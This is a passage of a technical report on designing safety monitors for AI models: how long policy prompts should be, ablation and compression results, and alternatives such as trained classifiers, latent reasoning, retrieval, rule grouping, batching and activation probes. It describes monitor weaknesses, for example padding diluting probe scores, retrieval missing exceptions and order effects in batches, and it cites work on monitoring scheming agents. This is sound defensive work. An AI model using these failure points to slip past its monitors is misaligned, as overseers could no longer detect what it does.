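OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test with several policies in the prompt at once. The larger model gave the right answer under every policy for 46.3% of inputs, and the smaller one for 43.6%. These figures are lower than the models' accuracy on any single policy because one wrong label makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judged each of 15 policies correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 15 right only 46% of the time. OpenAI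 doesn't report how many policies it used or how the models did with one at a time, so the test can't show how much each added policy reduces accuracy.

### Removing parts of a long prompt

Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) is the most detailed test of which parts of a specification matter. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models and builds monitoring tools, started with a prompt of about 281 lines in 15 sections. The prompt asks a model to read the whole transcript of a coding agent and score one type of failure from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic). The researchers wrote a version for each of five failures: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, security problems and unauthorized deletions. They collected 1,094 transcripts, between 211 and 231 for each failure, and had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score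 them. The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so the models reasoned only in the steps the prompt told them to write out.

The reference scores came from a more elaborate system that combines the judgments of several models. Apollo Research found that, with the full prompt, a monitor's score differed from the reference score by an average of 0.975 points. The rank correlation, which measures how well a monitor orders the transcripts by severity, was 0.827, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then removed one part of the prompt at a time.

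| Part removed | Lines left | Change in error | Change in rank correlation |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Written reasoning steps | 75% | +0.254 | −0.073 |
| Severity scale describing each score | 93% | +0.084 | +0.003 |
| Worked example | 81% | +0.045 | +0.007 |
| Instruction to judge only the agent's own actions | 93% | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Lists of mitigating and aggravating factors | 91% | +0.001 | −0.004 |
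| Definition of the failure | 93% | −0.008 | +0.002 |
| Questions about context, with the factor lists | 87% | −0.017 | +0.002 |
| Lists of violations, acceptable practices and edge cases | 86% | −0.028 | +0.005 |

Apollo Research resampled the transcripts and estimated that chance alone could change the error by about 0.04 and the rank correlation by about 0.05. Only the top three rows show a larger change in error, and the change for the worked example is barely larger. For rank correlation, only the reasoning steps show a larger change.

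Without the severity scale, the scores changed but the transcripts stayed in nearly the same order. An operator who flags everything above a threshold could therefore omit the scale, reset the threshold, and flag nearly the same transcripts. An operator who acts on the score itself, for instance by waking an engineer for anything above 8, needs the scale.

Apollo Research also warns that the test is partly circular. The system that produced the reference scores used the same severity scale, so a monitor without the scale was bound to match them less closely. The 0.084 may therefore overstate how much the scale improves a monitor's judgment. The other comparisons have the same problem, since they favor any version that keeps the scale.

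Built-in reasoning can replace much of the written procedure. Removing all the steps but keeping a short example cut the prompt to about 67 lines and raised the error by 0.330. The gap in error between this version and the full prompt fell to 0.109 with built-in reasoning set to medium and 0.062 with it set to high. The full prompt gained nothing from built-in reasoning. An operator with a reasoning model can save much of the space used by written steps, but must still leave room for the reasoning.

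The parts near the bottom of the table each add little error when removed alone, but removing them together can add much more. Dropping the definition, the context questions, the factor lists and the lists of violations left 66% of the lines and added only 0.013 to the error. Dropping the instruction about the agent's own actions as well brought the increase to 0.059, and then removing the severity scale and the worked example brought it to 0.471. Those last two had added a total of 0.129 when removed separately from the full prompt, but they added 0.412 when removed together after the other parts were gone.

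This is probably because the parts overlap. In the prompt about credentials, the list of acceptable practices mentions placeholder keys and keys loaded from environment variables, and the severity scale gives both as examples of a score of 1. The prompt can omit either passage if it keeps the other.

### Compressing the prompt

Apollo Research also rewrote the prompt in fewer words. One version dropped the context questions and the instruction about the agent's own actions, and condensed the rest to reach 45% of the original length. It added 0.044 to the error, just above the noise floor. Versions that were shortened by deleting whole parts, leaving 41% to 52% of the lines, added between 0.16 and 0.19.

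That comparison somewhat favors compression, because the compressed version kept both the severity scale and the worked example, while each version shortened by deletion lacked one or the other. A fairer test uses a version compressed to 26% of the original length, which dropped the worked example but kept every other section in terse form. It raised the error by 0.064. The version that deleted the example and several other sections was longer, at 41% of the original, but raised the error by 0.191. Covering every point briefly therefore seems to work better than covering a few in full. Compression still has a limit, since at 12% of the original length the error rose by 0.173 and the rank correlation fell by 0.053.

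The averages hide differences between failures. The 12% version added 0.610 to the error for exposed personal data and almost nothing for security problems. Each failure has only about a fifth of the transcripts, so the noise is roughly twice as large, but 0.610 is still far larger than the noise.

Whether compression is worthwhile depends on how many calls it saves. Take the earlier example of a monitor with an 8,000-token window, 500 tokens reserved for its answer and a document of 42,000 tokens. Suppose that its 4,000-token specification shrank in the same proportions as Apollo Research's prompt, with the same effect on the error:

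| Version | Specification, in tokens | Calls | Total input tokens | Added error |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Full | 4,000 | 12 | 90,000 | 0 |
| 45% | 1,800 | 8 | 56,400 | 0.044 |
| 26% | 1,040 | 7 | 49,280 | 0.064 |
| 12% | 480 | 6 | 44,880 | 0.173 |

The first round of compressing the rules saves four calls and adds barely measurable error, while the last saves only one call and nearly triples the added error. A monitor with a 131,072-token window could read the document in one call with any of the four versions of the rules, so using the shortest would save only 3,520 of 46,000 tokens. Its operator has little reason to use anything shorter than the full version, unless the monitor's effective context length is so short that the document has to be split anyway.

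### What detail buys

The argument for long specifications is that reasonable people would classify some content differently. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco wrote separate specifications, which they call constitutions, for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Each lists the elements that must be present for a violation, the exclusions, the boundaries with neighboring categories and worked examples. The one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines.

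Six models labeled 1,200 real ChatGPT conversations per category, once using a one-paragraph definition and once using the constitution. Berlin and Swanda weighted the results to match ordinary traffic and counted how often each of the other models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6. For harassing content, the disagreements per 1,000 conversations were:

| Model | With a paragraph | With the constitution |
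| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 42.2 | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 29.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 66.2 | 6.8 |

The largest improvement was a factor of 57, for GPT-5.4 Mini's judgments of whether the user intended harassment. Berlin and Swanda attribute the gains to explicit exclusions. Models given only a paragraph flagged fiction with no real target, hostility toward the AI itself and security questions that have legitimate uses, all of which the constitutions address.

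Some of the agreement may come from flagging less. Under the harassment constitution, the model should flag only when every required element is unambiguously present, and two monitors that flag almost nothing will almost always agree. Human labels offer some reassurance, since on 392 test conversations, GPT-5.4's verdicts on non-violent crime were closer to people's with the constitution than with any of five shorter definitions. But those people also worked from the constitution, so the result shows that the model followed it and can't show that its criteria are right.

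A detailed rule can also be wrong. The first harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures, and it missed 65% of the violations in the test conversations. Of the 26 misses, 17 were requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians. After a series of narrow changes, the miss rate fell to 48% and the false positive rate fell from 1.7% to 1.2%. F1, a score that combines recall and precision, rose from 0.47 to 0.65.

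Small models may not be able to use the detail in longer rules. In 93% of the disagreements between GPT-5.4 Nano and Opus, Nano was the one that flagged the conversation, typically because it matched a harmful keyword and didn't apply the exclusion that followed. With such a model, the exclusions still use tokens but provide only part of their benefit.

Majumdar and colleagues gave models different combinations of three parts of Bluesky's policy: 242 words of label descriptions, 1,574 words of community guidelines explaining the reasons for moderation, and 1,198 words of detailed rules on each label's scope and exceptions. They tested the models on real posts that team members had labeled. On 1,000 random posts, the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The community guidelines helped less, although they were longer, and adding them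 to the detailed rules made some models flag slightly more posts. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, where the harm was usually clear, extra text made little difference.

Two open models gave the same verdict on 95% to 96% of the random posts whichever version of the rules they read. Changing the verdict on the other 4% to 5% can still matter a great deal, because only 27 of the 1,000 posts were harmful. A monitor that catches 18 of them and raises 40 false alarms has a precision of 31%. If better rules remove 20 of those false alarms, its precision rises to 47%.

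The researchers also asked models to quote the rules behind their verdicts on the already moderated posts. Gemma 4, one of the open models, left half of the policy's 177 rules uncited. Deleting those rules could be a mistake, because the posts came from only nine categories of harm and may never have raised the subjects the rules cover. A model's quotations may also not show what determined its verdict.

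The added text slowed Gemma 4 from about 61 posts a minute to 49. The cost of running GPT-5.6 on the whole benchmark rose from $17 to $63, partly because the model reasoned more when the policy was longer. Examples can slow a model much more than rules do. Showing Gemma 4 ten past decisions for each label, many with images, gave slightly lower accuracy on random posts than the full written policy and made it about 6.5 times slower.

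### What a summary can lose

*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had a model research moderation policies on the web and write them up as rules. On an OpenAI test set, replacing one-sentence definitions with these policies raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 for one small monitor and from 0.810 to 0.831 for another. Six randomly chosen examples did worse than the one-sentence definition, which supports OpenAI's advice to choose examples close to the line between violating and acceptable content.

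The team then tested policies for advertisements, using GPT-4o as the monitor. Summarizing the generated rules lowered F1 by 0.9 points for financial claims and 2.6 for misleading ads, a loss that Wu and colleagues describe as 1 to 2 points. They suggest that the summary dropped rare qualifiers that decide borderline cases. The evidence for this is thin, because the summary did better than the full rules in both categories, by 1.7 and 3.9 points, when GPT-4o judged each ad ten times and the majority judgment was used.

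The content of the rules mattered far more than their length. For financial claims, the section written by the company's own experts scored 0.833 and the generated one 0.597. Wu and colleagues explain that this category requires company-specific compliance language, which a web search can't supply. Such language may be a qualifier of only a few words, and a model that summarizes the policy has no record of a costly dispute that once depended on it.

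### More rules in one call

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, 2026) tested how models handle more rules and rules that affect one another. It paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The simplest has about 16 independent rules. The next keeps those rules and adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditions, which can make one stricter. The hardest has a similar structure but uses invented concepts that the model has to learn from the prompt. The model must list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven.

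| Policy | Rules, on average | Input tokens, on average | GPT-5.5, exact matches | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, exact matches | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule per call |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Independent rules | 16.1 | 1,600 | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 2,800 | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| With invented concepts | 33.0 | 4,300 | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

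All of these inputs fit easily in the models' context windows, so the losses don't come from exceeding them. Some of the decline comes from having more rules to get right. If a model judges each rule independently with accuracy p, it gets all K of them right with probability p to the power K. Under that rough assumption, GPT-5.5's accuracy per rule was about 96% on both the independent rules and the policies with exceptions, then fell to 94% with invented concepts. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, it fell from 94% to 87% and then 83%. GPT-5.5's decline therefore came mainly from having more rules, while the guard model also got worse at judging each rule once the rules affected one another.

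Judging one rule per call restored most of the guard model's accuracy on policies with exceptions. But Zhang and colleagues also organized the relevant policy text around each rule in advance, so the model no longer had to find the exceptions that applied. An operator would have to organize the text the same way and pay for about 29 calls per conversation. GPT-5.5 gained little from the change overall and did worse on the independent rules.

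Exceptions caused most of the errors on the policies that included them. Models often applied an exception based on one phrase, despite other text showing that it didn't apply. More reasoning helped mainly on the harder policies. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to its highest setting increased its average score, which gives credit for near matches, by 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and by 14.5 points on policies with invented concepts. A specification with many exceptions may therefore need more room for reasoning as well as for its own text.

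Exact-match scoring is stricter than most monitors need. A monitor that only has to flag the conversation succeeds if it recognizes any one broken rule. Errors on individual rules matter more when the verdict depends on a single rule, or when the company needs to know which rule a user broke.

### How the findings fit together

Apollo Research and Berlin and Swanda both used about 300 lines of rules for a single type of violation, so the number of categories covered can't explain why their results differ. However, they compared those lines with different shorter versions. Berlin and Swanda used a paragraph, while Apollo Research tested versions of 127, 74 and 34 lines, and the shortest of them also did badly. Berlin and Swanda didn't test a compressed version of their constitution or remove its parts one at a time. A specification of about a hundred carefully chosen lines could be consistent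 with both results.

The two do seem to conflict over exclusions. Apollo Research could remove its lists of violations and acceptable practices without harm, while Berlin and Swanda credit such rulings with most of their improvement. The difference may be due to what the model already knows. A model that writes code knows that a placeholder is not a leaked key, and the severity scale also covered this. But no model can know in advance whether a particular company wants to flag users who insult its chatbot. Rules are most useful where the company's answer differs from the model's default.

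Those may also be the rules that a model is most likely to neglect. *LPG* (2026), a study of guard models that reason about policies, found that models reasoning freely often skim the policy and fall back on ideas of safety from their training. Including a rule that contradicts the monitor's defaults may therefore not be enough, and an operator should check that the monitor follows it.

The number of rules explains more of the difference between the two tests of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b than length does. With the 300-line harassment constitution, the model agreed closely with much larger ones. On SafePyramid's policies with exceptions, it matched the correct list only 2.3% of the time, although the policy and conversation together averaged just 2,800 tokens. The tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a long document about one decision can be easier to apply than a short one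 that requires 29 decisions. OpenAI's range of 400 to 600 tokens is therefore a sensible first target for each policy, but a company with a contested category has good reason to exceed it.

None of these studies lengthened the rules and the content together. A specification that works on short posts may do worse when the monitor also has to read 50 pages, so the operator has to test the specification with content of that length.

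### Finding the right length

1. **Write the rules in full, with a separate document for each category.** Include the definition, the elements that must all be present, the exclusions and which rule wins in a conflict. OpenAI advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person. To find gaps, Berlin and Swanda have models from different developers label the same conversations and trace each disagreement to the passage that failed to settle it.

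2. **Collect borderline cases for every rule.** Each rule needs several violations that it alone catches, or several harmless inputs that it alone protects. A random sample won't supply them, because a rule that decides one input in 1,000 will probably not come up at all among 200. Collect the most cases for the decisive clauses, the rules that settle the verdict where a mistake would matter most.

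3. **Measure the noise.** Run the full specification several times on the same cases and count how many verdicts change. Berlin and Swanda note that the same model can give different labels to a borderline case from one run to the next.

4. **Compress the wording but keep every part.** Check by hand that each "unless", "only if", number and named exception is still there, then compare the verdicts with those from the full version.

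5. **Remove one part at a time.** For each part, count the verdicts that become wrong and those that become right, separately for each category. If a part has no real effect, six changed verdicts will all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Two or three changes prove very little.

6. **Remove all the apparently unnecessary parts together.** If the verdicts get worse, some of those parts were covering for one another. Restore them one by one, starting with the shortest.

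7. **Keep whatever changes verdicts on borderline cases for the better.** Stop cutting when a shorter version no longer saves a call or a meaningful amount of money. Then measure the effective length again with the final specification.

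## Taking rules out of the prompt

Even after careful cutting, a specification may be too long to send with every piece of content. Several methods keep detailed rules without including all of them in every call, but most either make rules slower to change or create a new way to miss a violation.

### Training a classifier on examples of the rules

A company can train a classifier to apply the rules instead of including them in the prompt. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a written constitution that lists permitted and restricted content. A language model uses the constitution to write labeled examples, and the classifier learns from those. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on about 70,000 such prompts, half of them requests for information about building biological weapons and half harmless.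 They also varied the examples, for instance by translating them, so that the training data would include the same request in many forms.

As with Llama Prompt Guard 2, the finished classifier's rules take up no context. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first published version. It used 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation, partly because a lightweight first check decided which exchanges the full classifier would read. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious weakness.

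But when a rule changes, the company has to edit the constitution, generate new examples, retrain the classifier, reset its threshold and test it again. The classifier also needs enough examples of a rare exception to learn it, and its score doesn't show which rule the content broke.

Generated examples can be misleading too. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used a constitution to generate 2,000 transcripts, half of them showing agents that secretly pursued harmful goals. The transcripts were used to choose a monitor's prompt rather than to train its weights. On 7,500 more realistic transcripts, a prompt picked from a simple comparison of candidates did as well as one heavily optimized by software. Further optimization fitted the monitor more closely to the generated transcripts without improving it on the realistic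 ones. A classifier trained on generated data could have the same problem, so its operator should test it on real traffic.

Training can also move the details of a rule into the weights while leaving a shorter version in the prompt. For *SingGuard* (2026), a guard model that accepts custom policies, a larger model judged each training case against the full rules, including their sub-clauses, examples and exceptions. The guard model learned from those judgments with shorter prompts, some of which summarized the rules or focused on their titles. This saves context, but if a sub-clause appears only in the training data, editing it has no effect until the model is retrained.

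A monitor can also keep enforcing a rule it learned in training after the rule is removed from the prompt. *LPG* tested this by taking violating inputs and deleting only the broken rules from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, while DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to follow written policies, did so in only 36%. An operator who withdraws a rule from a trained monitor should check that the monitor stops enforcing it.

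### Shortening the reasoning instead of the rules

Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) shortens the reasoning that a monitor would otherwise write before its verdict. The full text of the policy stays in the prompt on every call, although the method's name could suggest that the policy is compressed.

A monitor that reasons in words might first describe what the user wants, then discuss which rules apply, and then answer. LPG replaces the first two steps with ten latent tokens, which are lists of numbers that the model feeds back into itself without turning them into words. Four represent the user's intent and six represent the relevant rules. LPG then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". During training, a larger model wrote out its reasoning, and LPG learned to encode the main points in the ten tokens.

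In the budget formula, LPG reduces R, the room for reasoning and the answer, and leaves S unchanged. That can still save many calls when space is tight. For the monitor with an 8,000-token window and a 6,500-token specification, cutting R from 500 tokens to 20 would increase the space for content from 1,000 tokens to 1,480, and reading the 42,000-token document would take 29 calls instead of 42.

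Across two tests with custom policies, *LPG* reports averages of 84.5% accuracy and 0.75 seconds per input. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model of the same size that writes out its reasoning, averaged 71.1% and 8.4 seconds. Much of the accuracy difference comes from LPG's training. On the harder test, a version with the same training data but no latent tokens scored 68.1%, compared with 72.2% for the ten-token version and 73.1% for a version with written reasoning. The latent tokens therefore kept about four fifths of the accuracy gain from written reasoning.

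The researchers removed training examples whose input and reasoning together exceeded 800 tokens, so these results provide little evidence about long documents. The verdict names the broken rule, but a reviewer who disagrees has no written argument to check.

### Retrieving only the relevant rules

Retrieval does shorten the policy text. The operator stores the rules in a database, and a search step puts only those that seem relevant to an item into the prompt. But a monitor can't apply a written rule that it never receives. If the search finds the needed rule with probability q, and the monitor recognizes the violation with probability r once it has the rule, the chance of matching a violation to its rule is

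q × r.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) compares retrieved rules with complete rule lists. The main test used 2,829 pairs of Reddit comments. One comment in each pair broke a named rule of its community, and the other didn't. A model called Jev had to choose the broken rule or answer "no rules broken". For each comment, a search found the five most similar past decisions from the same community. Jev saw these decisions with either all the community's rules or only the rules that the five past comments had broken.

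| Rules in the prompt | Violations matched to the right rule | Compliant comments passed | Correct overall |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| All | 43.9% | 63.2% | 53.6% |
| Retrieved | 28.7% | 87.6% | 58.2% |

Retrieval raised overall accuracy, but Jev correctly identified about a third fewer violations. Half of the comments were compliant, so a model that always answered "no rules broken" would have scored 50%. The drop in false alarms is still a benefit, and some operators might accept the tradeoff.

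The search caused most of the loss. Mazzoni and Failla report how often it found the broken rule for each type of rule. Weighted by the number of comments, these rates average about 42%, so even a perfect reader of the retrieved rules would have matched fewer violations than Jev did with the full list. The rate was 12% for rules against reposts and 8% for rules about location. In about half of cases, the training data contained no past decision under the broken rule, so searching past decisions could not have found it. A newly written rule always starts without past decisions. Searching the text of the rules would avoid this gap, although it could miss violations worded differently from the rule.

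Retrieval worked better where past decisions were plentiful. In the six communities with the most data, Jev correctly matched 66.0% of violations when given the retrieved rules and 62.3% when given the full list. It also passed more of the compliant comments with the retrieved rules. But in a test of Facebook's hate-speech policy, retrieval lowered the share of correctly matched violations from 54.3% to 44.1%, even though all 41 rules had past cases. A second model, Laya, matched fewer than 7% of violations in the main test with either set of rules, so its results are weak evidence about whether retrieval helps.

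A search can also find a rule and miss its exception. One sample policy from Zhang and colleagues has 32 rules, of which six are exceptions and ten are conditional. A search for text resembling the content could return only the prohibition, and the monitor would flag something the policy allows. The operator can prevent this by storing each rule and its exceptions as a single entry.

Decisive clauses should go into every prompt, whatever the search returns. For the other rules, the operator can measure q by running the search on each rule's borderline cases and counting how often it returns that rule. No search is necessary when the software already has the information to select the right rules. *Agent Gym* (2026), a system for checking and correcting the work of AI agents, divides its checks into phases and includes only the section of the rule book for the current phase.

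### One call per group of rules

An operator can instead apply every rule but divide the rules among several calls. Suppose that the 6,500-token specification consists of 500 tokens of general instructions, which every call needs, and 6,000 tokens of rules. With g equal groups of rules, the space left for content in each call is

C = W − R − 500 − 6,000/g,

and the number of calls is g × ceil(L/C). For the 42,000-token document and the 8,000-token window, with 500 tokens reserved for the answer, this gives:

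| Groups of rules | Specification per call | Content per call | Calls | Total input tokens |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 6,500 | 1,000 | 42 | 315,000 |
| 2 | 3,500 | 4,000 | 22 | 161,000 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 27 | 193,500 |
| 6 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 42 | 315,000 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 6,500 | 84 | 588,000 |

Splitting the rules into two groups cuts both calls and tokens by about half, because each call has four times as much room for content. With more groups, rereading the document for each group adds more tokens than the extra room saves, and six groups use exactly as many calls and tokens as one. In a 131,072-token window, where everything fits in one call, any split only increases token use, from 48,500 tokens with one group to 91,000 with two and 261,000 with six.

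Dividing the rules can also improve accuracy. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines interference as the verdict on one rule depending on which other rules are in the call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges criteria separately to avoid a related problem, the halo effect, in which an impression on one criterion influences the scores for others. The gains can be large, as they were for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on Zhang and colleagues' policies with exceptions.

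Related rules should stay together, so that the monitor sees a prohibition with its exceptions. *PASTA* (2026), a system that checks descriptions of AI models against several policies, uses a language model to group related articles. Each request contains 10 to 15 comparisons between a section of the description and a policy article. *PASTA* reports that this is a good balance, since larger requests mean fewer calls but make errors more likely, especially near the end of a long answer.

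Every extra group also adds a chance of a false alarm. If six groups each wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs, and their errors are independent, the monitor as a whole wrongly flags almost 6%, so the operator has to set the threshold for the combined verdict.

A monitor can reduce the compute it spends on rereading the content for each rule. *SingGuard* has a mode that processes the content once, then checks it against each rule separately and in parallel. An operator using an ordinary model can get some of the same saving by putting the content before the rules and caching it.

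### Several items under one copy of the rules

When items are short, the rules can take up far more of the input than the content. Batching puts many items in one prompt with a single copy of the rules, and the monitor gives a verdict on each. If the rules take 4,000 tokens and each post takes 100, judging posts one at a time takes 4,100 input tokens per post. A batch of 25 posts takes 6,500, or 260 per post.

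*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) takes its title from this saving. It compared accuracy on batched texts with accuracy on single texts, but ran each condition only once, in one shuffled order. That can show whether average accuracy falls, but not whether the verdict on a particular post depends on the posts around it.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested that directly. They had five small open models judge 2,000 social-media comments for harm and 2,000 short exam answers for correctness, then shuffled the items into new batches of 25 and asked again. Between 11% and 22% of the decisions changed, at least 6.5 percentage points more than when they reworded the instruction or renamed the items. The models still ranked items in agreement with human labels about as well as when they judged each item alone, because changes in opposite directions largely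 canceled out. For four larger models, 6% to 15% of decisions changed.

The effect arises because a model writing the verdict on the twelfth item has already read the other 24 items and written eleven verdicts. When Xie and Alanwar replaced the earlier verdicts with verdicts from another batch, 7% to 23% of decisions changed. Replacing the other items' texts instead changed 9% to 26%. The first item was the most stable because the model had not yet written any verdicts.

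Decisions about borderline posts change most often. If a post is flagged in a fraction p of possible batches, two random batches disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). That is about 2% for a post flagged in 99% of batches and 50% for one flagged in half of them. On an easier task, judging whether reviews were positive, only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed.

Xie and Alanwar judged every batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict, but 52% to 60% of the changes remained. The majority verdict from fifteen different random batches still disagreed with the verdict on the item alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time and caching the rules. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 4,000 tokens of rules cost as much as 400 uncached tokens, and judging a single post costs as much as 500. That is about twice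 the cost per post of the uncached batch, but an eighth of the original cost.

Asking for one answer about a whole collection is riskier still. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) gave 15 models 2,000 short texts and asked which of two labels was more common. For every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst orderings of the same texts, and for some by about 90. In 72% of 222 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers, the model mainly discussed consecutive texts from the beginning, typically stopping within the first 200. An operator should therefore require a verdict on every item and check that none is missing, instead of asking whether anything in the batch breaks the rules.

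### Probes on the guarded model's activations

A probe reuses the activations of the chatbot it monitors, so it doesn't need written rules or a separate pass over the content. It also covers everything the chatbot processes, so it doesn't have to leave out any of the prompt for lack of space.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

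Padding dilutes the score of a probe that averages over tokens. If each token of a 100-token violation scores 0.9 and each of 9,900 padding tokens scores 0.05, the average is 0.0585, close to the 0.05 for padding alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe using this average did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested.

Their remedy was an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens the most weight. If s is the score of token t, the running value is

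EMA(t) = 0.5 × s + 0.5 × EMA(t − 1),

and the final score is the highest value that EMA reaches anywhere in the input. In the example, four tokens into the violation the running value has climbed from 0.05 to about 0.85. The amount of padding makes no difference, because the influence of earlier tokens halves at each step and the maximum preserves the peak.

This makes the probe sensitive to brief runs of high scores that occur by chance. Two harmless tokens in a row that happen to score 1 would lift the running value from 0.05 to 0.76. In Kramár and colleagues' test on Gemini, the probe with the moving average missed only 1.7% of the attacks in very long prompts, where plain averaging had missed nearly all of them. But its false positive rate rose to 13.6% on very long harmless prompts and reached 75% on harmless conversations about computer security. The probe that took the highest average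 over ten tokens struck a better balance between missed attacks and false positives.

Training can also make isolated spikes less likely. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training and gave more weight to the positions with the highest harm scores. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to defeat the safeguards, their probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the researchers cut these exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

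Adding a rule requires labeling new examples, as it does for a trained classifier, and training a new probe, although the training takes little compute. A reviewer can use the token scores to find the suspicious passage, but the scores don't show which rule applies or why the passage was flagged.

The operator also needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a commercial AI service usually lack. Even companies that run their own models need special software. Serving systems process many users' requests together and rearrange them at every step, so without careful tracking, a probe could assign one user's activations to another. *Undercurrent* (2026), a tool for running probes, addresses this problem.

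### Choosing a method

Rules that rarely change and apply to all traffic are the best candidates for a trained classifier or a probe. Rules that change often, depend on exceptions or lead to decisions that users can appeal are better left in the prompt. If space is short, each call can include fewer of them.

| Method | Context used by the rules | Cost of changing a rule | Ability to explain a verdict | Main failure |
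| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constitution-trained classifier | None | High: new examples, training and tests | Low: usually a score or label | Misses cases unlike its training examples |
| LPG | The full policy; only the reasoning is shorter | Low: edit the text and retest | Medium: names the rule, gives no reasons | Unproven on long content |
| Retrieved rules | A few rules per call | Low: edit the database and retest the search | High: cites the retrieved rule | The search misses the needed rule or its exception |
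| One call per rule group | One group per call, all groups in total | Low: edit one group | High: shows which group or rule triggered the flag | Repeated reading and more false alarms |
| Batched items | One copy shared by the batch | Low: edit the text | Medium: can cite a rule, but neighbors may have affected the verdict | Verdicts depend on the other items and their order |
| Activation probe | None | Medium to high: new examples, cheap training | Low: can locate a passage but not name a rule | Averaging hides short violations; taking the maximum adds false alarms |

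## Choosing where the rules go and which comes first

An operator who keeps rules in the prompt can put the specification before the content, after it, or partly in both places, and can list the rules within it in any order. Neither choice changes the length of the input much, but both can change the monitor's verdicts, and the position of the specification also affects cost.

### Before the content, after it, or both

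Gpt-oss-safeguard takes its policy in the system message, which comes before the user message containing the content. In language models of this kind, the computation for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Putting the policy first therefore lets the model process every passage of the content in light of the policy, which it could not do if the policy came at the end.

The same property makes caching possible. If many calls begin with identical text, the model would compute the same results for that text each time, so the software can store and reuse them. The rules can be part of this shared opening only if they come before the content, which differs from call to call. At GPT-6 Astra's rates for storing and reusing text, the monitor that needs 12 calls to check a 42,000-token document against a 4,000-token specification would pay as much for its 12 copies of the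 rules as for 9,400 ordinary input tokens if the rules come first, and 48,000 if they come last. The opening has to match exactly, so a date or request number at the top of the prompt that changes with each call prevents reuse of everything after it.

When a monitor asks many questions about one long document, putting the document first saves more than putting the questions first. Suppose a monitor with a larger window asks ten 100-token questions about the same document in separate calls. If the document comes first, the software can cache it, and the total is equivalent to about 91,000 tokens, compared with 421,000 if each question comes first.

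The argument for putting rules after the content is that the model reads them just before it answers. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends placing long documents (roughly 20,000 tokens or more) near the top of the prompt, above the question, instructions and examples. An earlier version, Anthropic's *long context tips*, adds that putting the question at the end improved responses by up to 30% in tests, especially with several complex documents. That figure dates from the Claude 3 models and measures general response quality, not how many violations a monitor finds. The tests also moved only a question, which may be one sentence long, so they are weak evidence for moving thousands of tokens of rules to the end.

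An operator can get most of both benefits by putting the full rules before the content and a short closing instruction after it. Martin and Roger's monitoring prompt put the categories of harm and the question before the transcript, and advice on how to analyze it and the required answer format after. The closing text has to be short because the software can't cache it and it takes space from the content. In the 12-call example, the chunks fill the available space exactly, so even 100 extra tokens per call would require a thirteenth call.

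The answer format is the instruction most worth repeating, because the software can't use a verdict it can't interpret. OpenAI advises stating the format near the top of the policy, with the other instructions, and again near the bottom, just before the examples. If the whole policy is in the system message, both copies come before the content. For long inputs, a third copy after the content adds only a few tokens, and the operator can test whether it reduces unreadable verdicts.

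### Reminders inside the content

Martin and Roger also tried placing reminders within the transcript. They had noticed that models could identify an inserted malicious command if the transcript ended right after it, so they added a reminder after every tool call (each point where the agent runs a command or uses other software) to look for malicious actions.

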